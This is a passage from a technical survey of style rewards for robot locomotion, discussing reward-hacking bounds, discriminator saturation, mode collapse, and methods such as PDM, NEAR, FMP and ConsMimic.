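| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on occupancy | Penalty on actions only |
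|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −1.29 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −12.29 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −74.8 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 6.24 |

(For the chatbot, the two penalties are equivalent.)

Every policy did worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than it with the penalty on occupancy. A penalty on actions alone did not help with insulin dosing, because slightly smaller doses can add up to very different blood sugar levels. These results are for the best of several penalty weights as judged by the true reward, which an engineer with only the proxy reward could not measure.

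In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tighten the bound by training against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For the example above, this gives 0.13 and −0.24, almost the same as before. They also point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Both theorems therefore apply only to policies that stay within the states the base policy visits.

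### Why the theorem does not cover style rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues did not apply their theorem to robots or style rewards. The extrapolation below treats the reward in simulation as the proxy, the reward on the real robot as the true reward, and the reference motion as the base policy's behaviour.

The biggest obstacle to using the theorem to rule out simulator exploits is that it assumes a single environment. The two rewards differ only in how they score the same states and actions. When a policy exploits a simulator, the scoring may be right but the physics wrong, so the real robot goes through different states. A policy could match the dog's motion exactly in simulation, with a divergence of zero, and still slip and fall on a real floor, which the theorem doesn't cover because the fall never happens in the simulator.

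The theorem also requires a base policy that acts in the training environment, and a recording of a dog doesn't provide one. The tracking policy that Zhang, Luo and colleagues train comes closer, since it controls the same simulated robot under the same simulated physics as the main policy. An engineer could run it on the real robot and estimate how well simulated and real rewards agree. But simulated and real physics would still differ, and a short recording would still leave most states unvisited.

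Finally, a policy can earn a high style reward and still have a large chi-squared divergence from the reference. Suppose a policy spends 1 percent of its time on an exploit that makes up 0.0001 percent of the reference, and otherwise matches the reference perfectly. The exploit contributes 0.01² ÷ 0.000001 = 100 to the divergence. With r at 0.8 and a proxy improvement of one standard deviation, the bound is about −6.3, which is useless as a guarantee. Yet with an ideal discriminator, the average style reward falls only from 0.750 to 0.745, because the reward is bounded and a rare exploit can lower its average only slightly, however extreme the exploit is.

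### Does the imitation method affect transfer?

Li and colleagues credit transfer mainly to domain randomization, accurate modelling and regularization. They write that there is "no intrinsic connection" between the choice of imitation algorithm and transfer. They add that adversarial methods are more sensitive to regularization, which can make it wrongly appear that certain regularizers work better with them.

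Successful hardware trials fit this view because they include both kinds of imitation reward, style and tracking. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* trained a G1 policy with a style reward and ran it on the real robot with no preparation beyond standard randomization of the simulator. Yang and colleagues used a tracking reward on a G1, randomized four properties of the robot, and added penalties on abrupt actions, joint limits and self-collision. Roux and colleagues also used a tracking reward, along with penalties on torque, joint acceleration, action changes and sliding feet, and limits on the joints and motors. Policies trained with either kind of reward can transfer to hardware, but all of these trials also used other measures, so we can't tell from them how much either reward contributed.

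Li and colleagues also compare imitation methods only with each other, so their claim could be right even if every imitation reward transfers better than a task reward alone. They describe reference motion as a possible regularizer and list regularization among the factors that determine transfer. Their claim is therefore compatible with the 2022 result if that result came from the dog's movement rather than the discriminator.

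A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities by training policies with a bare task reward, hand-designed terms, a tracking reward and a style reward, each with and without domain randomization. The two imitation rewards would use the same reference motion, every policy would use the same motor model, and each combination would need several training runs. If Li and colleagues are right, the drop in performance on the real robot should depend on the randomization and the regularizing penalties, and differ little between tracking and style.

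Researchers could test for exploitation without a robot by planting known errors in the simulator. They could train one set of policies with motors that respond instantly and another on a floor with twice the realistic grip, then correct each error and rerun the same policies. Motors without delay can encourage visible trembling, which a style reward should prevent. Extra grip allows gaits that may look normal, so a style reward based on joint movements should help much less in that case than one that includes contact forces.

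## When the policy exploits the learned reward

A style reward is a network's estimate of how natural a movement is, learned from a few seconds or minutes of motion data. A policy can exploit errors in that estimate, just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. A learned reward can also fail by scoring everything the policy tries equally badly, which gives the policy no signal for how to improve.

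An engineer can tell these failures apart by comparing the style score with the motion. If the motion is bad but the score is high, the policy is exploiting the reward. Bad motion with a low score that hardly changes means the reward gives the policy no guidance.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues produced a clear case of the first failure while testing their method, parallel-policy distribution matching (PDM). PDM trains one policy to track a clip and another to do a task, and uses a discriminator to compare them. In one test, both policies earned reward only for being hard to tell apart. The tracking policy's reward from the discriminator settled at about 0.69, the value for a perfect match. But neither policy could perform the running clip, because they had learned to match each other instead of the recording.

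### Saturation

Discriminator saturation usually happens early, when the policy's movements are still far from the reference. Li and colleagues explain that the discriminator then classifies every movement correctly, and the policy receives almost the same reward whatever it does. Such a reward cannot improve a policy. The learning algorithm makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, so if every action earns the same amount c, the average update is

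c × Σ ∇π(a|s) = c × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1.

If the A1 robot dog's style reward had saturated at 0, the foot vibration would have returned, because the total reward would have been just 0.35 times the task reward, and training on the task reward alone had caused the vibration. A style reward can discourage simulator exploitation only while it still scores better movements higher than worse ones.

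In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan (2024) measured how easily a discriminator can tell a policy's motion from recorded motion. Diwan trained a simulated humanoid with AMP, paused the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million steps, and retrained a discriminator on the policy's movements and the recordings. The discriminator reached 100 percent accuracy within 75 iterations. This does not show how often saturation ruins a normal training run, because the paused policy could not respond, 5 million steps is early in training, and the loss Diwan gives for the test omits AMP's gradient penalty.

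In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a full training run in which the learned reward may have failed to guide the policy. They trained a simulated G1 humanoid on seven seconds of recorded walking, with no task reward. When episodes started from recorded poses, AMP learned to walk at 0.48 metres per second. When every episode started from the same standing pose, the AMP policy never fell in 1,024 trials, but it stayed in place. A nearly constant positive reward would explain this, because a robot keeps receiving it just by staying upright. Zou and colleagues caution that saturation may not be the only cause. Their result also supports the earlier suspicion that some of AMP's success comes from starting episodes in recorded poses.

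### Shortcut features

A discriminator can also separate the two kinds of motion by a detail unrelated to how well the robot moves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that retargeting errors often introduce such a detail. Suppose the retargeted feet are 1 centimetre below the floor whenever they should be standing on it, while the simulated floor keeps the robot's feet at the surface. The discriminator can then classify every such frame correctly from foot height alone. A smooth stride and a stumble get the same low score, and the policy can raise it only by pressing the foot into a simulated floor that is too soft, the exploit described earlier.

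### Collapse onto one gait

In mode collapse, the policy settles on a few movements that satisfy the discriminator and does not reproduce the rest of the data. This can happen even with an ideal discriminator. In the earlier example, where the data contain equal amounts of trotting and cantering, a policy that only trots earns 0.56 per step, while a correct cantering step would earn almost 1, so the policy would increase its reward by learning to canter.

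But a policy that is just learning to canter fails at most steps, and those failed steps match neither gait and earn 0. If one step in three succeeds, cantering earns 0.33 on average, and training steers the policy back to trotting. Cantering earns more than trotting only once over 56 percent of its steps succeed. Starting some episodes in the middle of a recorded canter makes that threshold easier to reach.

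Li and colleagues describe several remedies for collapse. One gives both the policy and the discriminator a label for the type of movement. This prevents the policy from replacing all the cantering with trotting, although it can still fail to imitate some of the trotting clips.

### Parallel-policy distribution matching

PDM tries to remove the shortcut by taking the reference from a policy that controls the same simulated robot. Training for the real robot works like this:

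1. Whenever a simulated robot resets, the program assigns it to the tracking policy or the task policy with equal probability. There are 8,192 robots in total.
2. The tracking policy earns reward for following the retargeted clips. The physics stops it from copying their impossible parts.
3. The discriminator trains to tell the two policies apart from three consecutive steps of movement.
4. The task policy earns its task reward, plus a reward for movements that the discriminator attributes to the tracking policy.

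Both policies start from scratch, so the reference changes as the tracking policy improves. Only the task policy runs on the real robot, and it never receives the clips as input.

In the derivation of PDM, the matching reward is the logarithmic ratio described earlier, which has no lower limit. The version that Zhang, Luo and colleagues used for training does have one. If z is the discriminator's estimate of that logarithm, the reward is

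0.25 × (max(z, −2) + 2)

This gives 0.5 when a state is equally common under both policies, and 0 when it is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as common under the task policy. A state 1,000 times as common therefore gets the same penalty as one 10 times as common. In practice, PDM limits the penalty for strange movements much as AMP does.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared three methods in simulation on 12 clips, with three training runs each: AMP with ordinary retargeted clips, AMP with a fixed reference recorded from a finished tracking policy (AMP-Rollout), and PDM. The gap between the discriminator's average outputs for the two kinds of motion was smallest with PDM on all 12 clips. But PDM followed the clip more accurately than AMP on only 7 of the 12, and AMP-Rollout did so on 6. The improvements were largest for cartwheels and kicks, where AMP-Rollout was the most accurate. A better reference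 helped little for walking and running because the robot could already perform the retargeted clips.

A physically possible reference was not enough to prevent saturation. In another test, the researchers used a fully trained tracking policy as the reference and varied the random noise in its actions, while keeping the standard deviation of the task policy's noise at 0.05. When the tracking policy had no noise, the discriminator soon separated the two policies, as it does in AMP, and relied heavily on a few of its inputs. When the tracking policy's noise was also 0.05, the discriminator could barely separate them and used its inputs more evenly. At 0.1, it separated them about as well as at 0.03.

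The researchers say the noise spreads the reference over more states, so the discriminator overfits less. The match at 0.05 also suggests that the discriminator had been using the amount of jitter as a shortcut. But the task policy imitated the clip best at 0.03, so the noise level that makes the discriminator's task hardest, here 0.05, does not necessarily produce the best imitation.

On hardware, the 42-kilogram PM01 humanoid walked, crawled, jumped on two legs, got up after hard pushes, completed a forward flip and climbed stairs without cameras. With a single policy, it climbed boxes 0.40 and 0.56 metres high, although the reference motion showed only the lower one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues do not give success rates for these trials.

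When the researchers trained an AMP policy to get up in simulation, the robot ended up propped on its head. AMP's failures on such tasks probably overstate PDM's advantage, because the researchers acknowledge that their AMP baseline learned some tasks poorly. They used a well-tuned version for the 12 clips, where PDM's accuracy advantage was much smaller. PDM also takes 1.5 to 2 times as long per training iteration, and it did not eliminate mode collapse. The flip policy often skipped important parts of the reference motion and sometimes drifted towards just moving forward.

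### Could the simulator's errors come back through the reference?

Like other references generated in a simulator, PDM's references can contain the simulator's errors, and the discriminator can't detect an error that also appears in its references. If a soft floor lets the robot's foot sink 1 centimetre at every push-off, a discriminator trained on clips with clean foot contacts can detect the sinking, but PDM's discriminator can't, because its references come from a tracking policy whose feet sink too.

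This is a practical concern for the PM01, whose simulated ankle differs from the linkage on the real robot. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore replace the ankle-speed readings in the task policy's input with zeros, but the task policy and the tracking policy still move the same simulated ankle. If the tracking policy also makes an ankle movement that only the simulated joint allows, nothing would train the discriminator to penalize it.

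Several features of the method reduce this risk. The tracking policy has to stay close to recorded human motion, so large exploits would reduce its reward. It also has to work with friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6 and action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, which should rule out exploits that only work at one particular value. In the hardware experiments, the tracking policy got no reward for resembling the task policy. If it had, an exploit found by the task policy could have spread to the reference.

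The successful hardware trials suggest that any remaining exploits were not severe in those tasks. The researchers did not test for exploits directly, for example by planting a known error in the simulator.

### Measuring distance instead of classifying

Replacing the classifier with a measure of distance also prevents saturation. Suppose the reference knee angle is 0.5 radians, and the policy's angle improves from 0 to 0.3. A perfect classifier labels both angles as wrong and gives them the same reward. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the policy receives a higher reward.

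Robotics researchers began using Wasserstein objectives soon after AMP. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* applied one to incomplete demonstrations, and *HumanMimic* (2024) applied one to humanoid walking and gait changes. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, rewards from these objectives remain useful even when the discriminator is strong. But retargeting errors stay in the reference data, so the policy is still rewarded for imitating them.

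Zou and colleagues also base their reward on distance. Their program pairs the robot's recent movements with recorded ones, keeping the total distance between paired movements small. It then trains a network to score movements, including blends of the two movements in a pair. The network learns which direction leads towards the recording before the policy reaches it. The program refits the network after every batch of experience.

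When started from a fixed standing pose, the robot reached 0.34 metres per second with this method but fell in 129 of 1,024 trials. With AMP, it stood still. When started from recorded poses, it reached 0.73 metres per second with this method and did not fall. A version without the blended movements was slightly faster from recorded poses, at 0.78, so the blended movements seem to matter mainly when the policy starts far from the data. These results come from one training run per setting and one clip, with no hardware tests.

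Distance-based rewards can also have the wrong target. Zou and colleagues tried a simpler version that rewarded closeness to the average of the matched recordings. Averaging a frame with the left leg forward and one with the right leg forward produces a pose with the legs together. Averaging removed about 90 percent of the legs' speed, but the body was still supposed to travel at over 0.8 metres per second. The trained robots stayed upright but barely moved.

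### The differential discriminator

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) changes the discriminator's input to a list of errors. At each step, the program subtracts the robot's joint positions, speeds and other features from those in the matching frame of the clip. The discriminator receives only these differences, and its single example of correct motion is a list of zeros.

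Without a gradient penalty on the policy's errors, this discriminator would give a score of 1 for zero error and 0 for everything else. The penalty makes the score fall gradually as the error grows. The discriminator also adjusts to whichever combination of errors is hardest to remove at the time, which replaces the fixed weights in a tracking reward. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues report that a simulated humanoid and a simulated robot copied acrobatic clips about as well with this method as with the best hand-tuned tracking rewards.

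This is still a tracking reward, because it compares the robot with a particular frame. Skipping half of a clip increases the policy's errors, so mode collapse is much less of a danger. But the errors include the body's position in the world, so obeying a command to move at a different speed from the clip's still lowers the reward, as with *DeepMimic*.

### Rewards from models trained in advance

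The remaining repairs first train a model on the reference motion, then freeze it and use it as the reward. The policy cannot saturate this model because the model does not train on the policy's movements.

Diwan's method, NEAR, adds random noise of many different strengths to the recordings and trains an energy network to remove it. The network's output is higher the closer a movement is to the data. With strong noise, the reward covers a wide range of movements and can guide a beginner. With weak noise, it is precise but covers only movements close to the recordings. Training starts with strong noise and weakens it as the policy improves. This table gives the average pose error at the end of training, over five runs per task:

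| Task | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 m | 0.51 m |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 m | 0.65 m |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 m | 0.82 m |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 m | 0.32 m |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 m | 0.41 m |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 m | 0.58 m |

NEAR did about as well as AMP on walking and running, but clearly worse on the two tasks with a single clip. Diwan notes that a discriminator only has to separate two sets of movements, while an energy model has to learn the whole distribution of the data. The mummy walk lasts 5.4 seconds, not much longer than the dog recording. Pretrained rewards may therefore lose one of the main advantages of the 2022 method, its small data requirement.

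*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which also learns by removing noise from data. The program adds noise to the robot's recent movement, and the frozen model predicts that noise. The prediction is better for movements like those in the training data, so the reward is e^(−κ × error), where the error is averaged over three noise levels and κ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Mu and colleagues turned one model of 100 walking styles into 100 separate style rewards without retraining it. They report motion quality comparable to that of adversarial methods.

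Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues call their method the Flow-Matching Motion Prior, or *FMP*. Zou and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a reward that keeps learning, whereas Cheng and Zargarbashi's is frozen. At each time step, the program mixes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement with noise. The model turns this mixture into a plausible movement in four steps, and the policy earns more reward the closer its own movement is to the result. Because the target is an explicit motion, an engineer can inspect it to see which joints are lowering the reward. In tests on deliberately corrupted movements, the model removed jitter almost completely but corrected exaggerated poses and falls less well. All the policies ran on a real G1 without further training.

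### A learning discriminator or a frozen model

Cheng and colleagues compared both kinds of reward on two simulated tasks, walking to a goal and following steering commands. The table gives the Fréchet distance between the policy's motion and the data, a measure of how much their features differ in average and variation. A value of 1 means the motion is as close to the data as one part of the data is to another.

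| Style reward | Goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, learning alongside the policy | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| AMP, frozen after training on the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' FMP, frozen | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The discriminator produced the most natural motion by this measure when it kept learning, but once frozen and reused, it was no better than having no style reward. This is probably because it had last been trained to separate the recordings from a skilled policy's movements, so its scores for a new policy's early movements were close to arbitrary. It is unclear from the distances whether the new policies exploited its errors or got no guidance from it. SMP and FMP worked on both tasks because their models had learned what the recorded motion looks like rather than how it differs from one policy's movements.

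A discriminator that is still training can respond when a policy exploits it. If the policy earns reward with a movement that never occurs in the recorded data, the next training batch includes that movement as an example to reject. However, this also means that the reward keeps changing. When Diwan paused a policy and kept training its discriminator, the scores for that policy's movements still varied widely.

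A frozen reward model can't adapt to the policy, so an odd movement that scores well will still score well after a billion steps of training. A frozen reward that scores each movement separately also can't prevent mode collapse, because a policy that only trots gets no less reward for never cantering. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in simulated tennis, where most policies favoured the forehand even when the command called for a backhand. They measured the imbalance on a scale from 0, for equal success with both strokes, to 1, for success with only one. The imbalance was 0.24 with a lot of added noise and 0.73 with little, because with little noise the target stayed close to what the policy was already doing.

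Cheng and colleagues also tested a frozen reward that scored only part of the body. The Fréchet distance for the upper body rose from 17 to 735 when the reward scored only the legs, and the distance for the legs rose from 6 to 112 when it scored only the upper body. Every policy still reached its goals. The experiment shows how far a policy drifts in the parts of the body that aren't scored, but not whether it would exploit an error in how the reward scores the other parts.

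Neither Diwan nor Cheng and colleagues reports a clear case of that second kind. The closest is a weaker version of NEAR with fewer noise levels, where the character tended to jitter back and forth without going anywhere. Diwan found the same tendency with NEAR and AMP when a clip contained each movement in both directions. A reward that compares only pairs of consecutive states can't distinguish walking from rocking between two poses if both directions are in the data. But Diwan does not show that the jittering policies scored as well as walking ones, so the jittering policies may have been stuck rather than exploiting the reward.

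Stronger evidence of exploitation would be a frozen reward that rises while an independent measure of the motion gets worse. Diwan saw a version of this early in training, when the energy reward and the pose error rose together. But the motion looked better, and Diwan attributes the larger error to the broad reward used at that stage.

Engineers who use a frozen reward could check for exploits by training a new discriminator on the finished policy. They would learn more from the inputs it relies on than from its accuracy, since Diwan's discriminator reached 100 percent so easily. A millimetre's difference in foot height is probably harmless, but a vibrating joint is a reason not to run the policy on the robot.

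## Naturalness against task performance

Even a style reward that no policy can exploit may make a robot worse at its task. In the 2022 experiment, the A1 followed speed commands only slightly less accurately with the style reward than with the task reward alone. Other experiments show much larger drops in task performance, while in a few, motion data helped the robot do its task. "Natural" does not mean the same thing in all of these experiments.

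### How researchers measure naturalness

Loosely, a natural movement is one that a person or animal might plausibly make. The most direct way to measure naturalness is to ask people to score clips on a scale or pick the more natural of two. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot handwriting, notes that such judgments depend on how speed and force vary during a movement as well as on its path. Ratings take time to collect, so many papers report automatic measures instead.

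Some of these compare the robot's movement with a dataset. One is the Fréchet distance, which Cheng and colleagues used to compare learned and frozen rewards. For a single feature it equals

(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Suppose the recorded knee angle averages 0.5 radians with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the robot's averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This distance depends heavily on the choice of features. If they describe only single poses, a clip played backwards has a distance of 0 from the original, because it contains the same poses.

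*A Survey on Human Interaction Motion Generation* (2025) also lists "critic accuracy", which is how often a discriminator can tell real motion from generated motion. Lower accuracy counts as more natural. This metric is so close to AMP's style reward that training with AMP in effect optimises a policy for it.

Most measures of smoothness use jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Less jerk is not always more natural, since a motionless robot has none. In *Gesticulator* (2020), a system that generates gestures from speech, some versions moved with less jerk than people do, and raters preferred the ones closer to the human level. Raters also found a version with far too much jerk unnatural.

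Energy use is a weaker proxy for naturalness, because the gait that takes a robot the least energy may be one that no animal uses. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) treats energy efficiency and motion quality as separate factors, and tests a reward for each alone and both together.

### Where the measures disagree

*A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) includes a system that builds gestures out of stored human clips. Its gestures had a Fréchet distance of 2.4 from the reference data, closer than a generative model's (4.6) and even real human motion that the researchers had held back (4.7). Raters did not find the assembled gestures more natural, scoring them 2.95 against 3.11 for the generative model's, a difference that could be chance. The distance was probably low because the stored clips overlapped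 with the reference data. A robot that learns from 4.5 seconds of dog motion would have the same advantage if researchers scored it against that same motion.

*Human Motion Generation*, a 2023 survey, warns more generally that these distances depend on the dataset and on the network that extracts the features, and cites work in which the distances disagreed with human judges. *DisCoRD* (2024) asked people to rank three motion generators and compared the rankings with two automatic measures. The average correlation was 0.18 for errors in joint position and 0.48 for a measure based on jerk, so even the better measure left much of the ranking unexplained.

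Human judges can also miss differences in how a robot moves, because they can't see forces. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 people with a Unitree G1 at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second. The G1 ran the manufacturer's controller, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation. The robot's gait looks human, and its hip angles were very close to human hip angles. But its knee torque and power were much higher, and at low speeds its ankle hardly showed the peak that human ankles show in each stride.

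Feng and colleagues score similarity partly by the correlation between human and robot curves. Correlation ignores size, so a robot knee that always produced twice the human torque would still score a perfect 1. They therefore compare the work done at each joint separately. The people walked on a treadmill and the robot on the floor, and the robot's torques are estimates, so small differences between the two mean little.

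### Natural motion and transferable motion

The G1's gait works on the real robot even though it differs from human walking in torque, energy and symmetry. Stranger movements also transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one G1 policy on recordings of people walking in deliberately strange styles, including "Zombie", "Dinosaur" and one with the hands between the legs. The real robot held each posture while stepping, and it changed style within a step of a new command. A high style score therefore means that a movement resembles the data, which can itself be strange.

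Natural-looking motion can also fail, as the retargeted dance often did in a second simulator. In *ADP*'s push tests, the policy that imitated joint movements fell more often than the one that imitated forces and momentum. Naturalness may help transfer by discouraging violent movements that real motors can't follow, but a naturalness score doesn't measure transfer.

### Human ratings against reward earned

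Two studies of simulated humanoids asked people to compare policies that used motion data with policies that only maximized reward.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a single model trained with a discriminator on about 29 hours of motion capture. Given a new reward, the model picks a suitable behaviour without further training. The paper compared it with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained from scratch on each task. Across 45 reward tasks, Meta Motivo earned on average 61 percent as much reward as TD3, but fifty raters found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. On 50 tasks that required reaching a set pose, Meta Motivo succeeded 48 percent of the time and TD3 98 percent. Raters still found Meta Motivo more human-like in 69 percent of cases and TD3 in 6 percent.

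The missing 39 percent of reward is not a reliable measure of how much naturalness reduces task performance. Raters also judged whether each policy had done the task, and on the reward tasks Meta Motivo and TD3 succeeded about equally often, so some of TD3's extra reward did not reflect performance that people recognized as better. TD3 also had the advantage of training on each task. When the researchers enlarged Meta Motivo's networks from 25 million to 288 million parameters and changed their design, its share of the best reward rose from 61 to 72 percent, so at least part of the gap came from the limits of the model.

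*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) makes a closer comparison. Its method, Puppeteer, first trains a low-level controller to follow 836 motion clips, then freezes it and trains a second controller to send it targets for the head, hands and feet. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without motion data. Puppeteer and the baseline earned similar rewards on seven of eight tasks, so natural motion barely reduced performance on those seven. Forty-six raters judged which method's motion looked more natural. They chose Puppeteer in 96 percent of responses, rated the two equal in 4 percent, and never chose the baseline.

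The eighth task was climbing stairs, with a reward for forward speed. The baseline got a higher reward by rolling up the stairs, while Puppeteer walked. The paper calls this reward hacking. That label fits if the designers wanted a walking robot, but if they had only wanted speed, walking would have been the worse solution.

### When the data and the task conflict

A dataset can lack the speed, terrain or skill the task needs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid with 12 joints to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used a style reward for the first three gaits but not for running and jumping, where they had little reference motion and the robot needed larger, faster movements than the data contained. They report that this worked better than using the style reward for all five gaits, and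 every policy ran on the real robot.

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a style reward suits steady, repetitive gaits but limits explosive ones. The sprinting humanoid that Huang and colleagues trained with a style reward is a counterexample. People run and jump too, so the trouble with running probably came from the available recordings rather than the style reward.

A dataset can also contain the right motion among many that are irrelevant at that moment. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, by Mo, Gu and colleagues, tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to reach a target. They repeated every walking clip up to 100 times, so the dataset became mostly walking but still contained all the other clips. The return of an ordinary AMP policy fell from 408 to 361. This fits the earlier calculation that a style reward pushes the policy to use each gait as often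 as it appears in the data.

### How far a policy can go beyond a small dataset

Suppose the dog recordings contained no speed above 1.2 metres per second and the command is 2.0. With the task reward from the robot-dog experiment, a robot that stays at 1.2 earns e^(−0.8) + 0.5 ≈ 0.95. If it matches the recordings perfectly, its style reward is 0.75. With the 2022 weights, its total is

0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 0.82

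A robot that runs at 2.0 earns the full task reward of 1.5, which contributes 0.525 to the total. It earns more than it would by ignoring the command only if its style reward is above about 0.45. An ideal discriminator would give it a style reward of 0 because the speed never occurs in the data, so the robot would earn more by ignoring the command. A real discriminator may give a faster version of a recorded gait enough partial credit, but nobody sets that amount directly.

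Lowering the style weight removes the obstacle. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* weights the task reward at 0.9 and the style reward at 0.1, and uses 127 walking clips. At those weights, the slow robot in the example would earn 0.93 and the fast one at least 1.35, whatever the discriminator's output. But the style reward then has little influence on how the robot runs.

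Policies have gone moderately beyond their data. With four and a half seconds of recorded motion, the A1 could trot at speeds absent from the recordings, and the PM01 climbed a higher box than its reference motion showed. Puppeteer trained on gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 metres and had some success at up to 1.2 metres, though the gap widths were part of its task training, not its motion clips. All of these results extend a skill that the robot already had. Learning a missing skill is harder. Mo and colleagues say that their method cannot recover a behaviour that the reference data lacks, and Meta Motivo struggled with movements on the ground, such as crawling, despite having 29 hours of data.

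### Fixed weights or a limit on the loss

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replace the fixed style weight with a constraint. Their method, ConsMimic, looks for the policy that solves

maximize V_style(π), subject to V_task(π) ≥ α × V_best

V_style and V_task are the policy's expected discounted returns from the style and task rewards. V_best is the highest task return seen so far, and α is a fraction the engineer chooses. With α at 0.9, the policy may give up to a tenth of its best task return to imitate the demonstration.

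Training begins without any imitation, which gives a first value for V_best. After that, a multiplier λ rises whenever the task return is below the limit and falls when it is above. The algorithm updates the policy with a mixture of two advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected:

σ(λ) × A_task + (1 − σ(λ)) × A_style, where σ(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ))

At λ = 0 the two advantages count equally, and at λ = 3 the task advantage has 95 percent of the weight. The algorithm first rescales both to a common size, so the mixture doesn't depend on the units of the rewards, which avoids the problem with the sprinting humanoid's published weights.

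Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic on six simulated tasks in which the demonstrations matched the task imperfectly:

| Robot | Task | Demonstration | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Reach a target efficiently | A wavy path | 0.9 |
| ANYmal-D | Follow forward speeds | Mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
| ANYmal-D | Follow sideways speeds | Mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
| GR1 humanoid | Walk on flat ground | Motion on flat ground | 0.9 |
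| GR1 humanoid | Climb stairs | Motion on flat ground | 0.9 |
| GR1 humanoid | Cross stepping stones | Motion on flat ground | 0.9 |

The arm used a tracking reward, and the legged robots used a style reward. The baselines were a policy with no imitation and policies with a fixed imitation weight of 0.2 or 0.5. Each method had five training runs. The policies with a weight of 0.5 imitated best but failed on the stairs and the stepping stones. ConsMimic kept its task reward close to that of the policy without imitation, and it imitated more closely than every baseline that could do the task. On the arm, the policy did not follow the wavy path with α at 1.0, followed it partly at 0.9, and copied it fully at 0.8 while still meeting the limit.

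The poor match also caused a form of mode collapse, in which the robot kept repeating one part of the stride. To counter this, the researchers averaged the style reward over each movement and its mirror image, which raised the GR1's symmetry score on the stepping stones from 0.64 to 0.72 out of 1.

ConsMimic protects more than what this report calls the task reward. For ANYmal, the protected reward has two terms for speed and turning, plus ten hand-designed terms that include penalties on torque, power and joint limits. The GR1 reward has at least 15 hand-designed terms. The method therefore adds style to a full conventional reward and replaces none of it.

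The limit also applies only to the total. Suppose the best ANYmal policy earns 1.4 per step. With α at 0.7 the limit is 0.98, so the speed term could fall from 1.0 to 0.58 with everything else unchanged, which is hard to call "near-optimal". Two fixed weights are also a weak baseline, since a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 might have done nearly as well. The more practical advantage is that an engineer can choose α by deciding how much performance to give up, whereas the effect of a style weight becomes clear only after training.

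A real ANYmal-D running back and forth at 2 metres per second did 1,337 joules of mechanical work without imitation and 1,143 with it, a saving of 14.5 percent. This is a rare energy comparison on hardware, but the standard deviations were 515 and 450 joules. If the sample is the eight rounds the robot ran, the standard error of the difference is about 240 joules, which is more than the saving. The change in gait is clearer, with each foot spending 0.37 seconds in the air per step instead of 0.28 (standard deviations 0.04 and 0.02).

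Cheng and colleagues combine the rewards in yet another way for their walking tasks, by multiplying them:

task × (β + (1 − β) × style) × smoothness

A robot that stands naturally but in the wrong place earns little, because its low task reward scales down the other reward terms. With the constant β, the robot earns some reward for progress even while it moves poorly. If β is 0.2 and the robot moves smoothly, a perfect task reward and a style reward of 0.5 give a total reward of 0.6.

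### Priors that depend on the situation

A constraint limits the damage from irrelevant motion but doesn't help the policy find the motion that is relevant. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ConsMimic can't separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones. Engineers can sort the motion by hand, as in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, which switches to another discriminator when the robot has fallen. Two other methods from 2026 give the prior a description of the situation.

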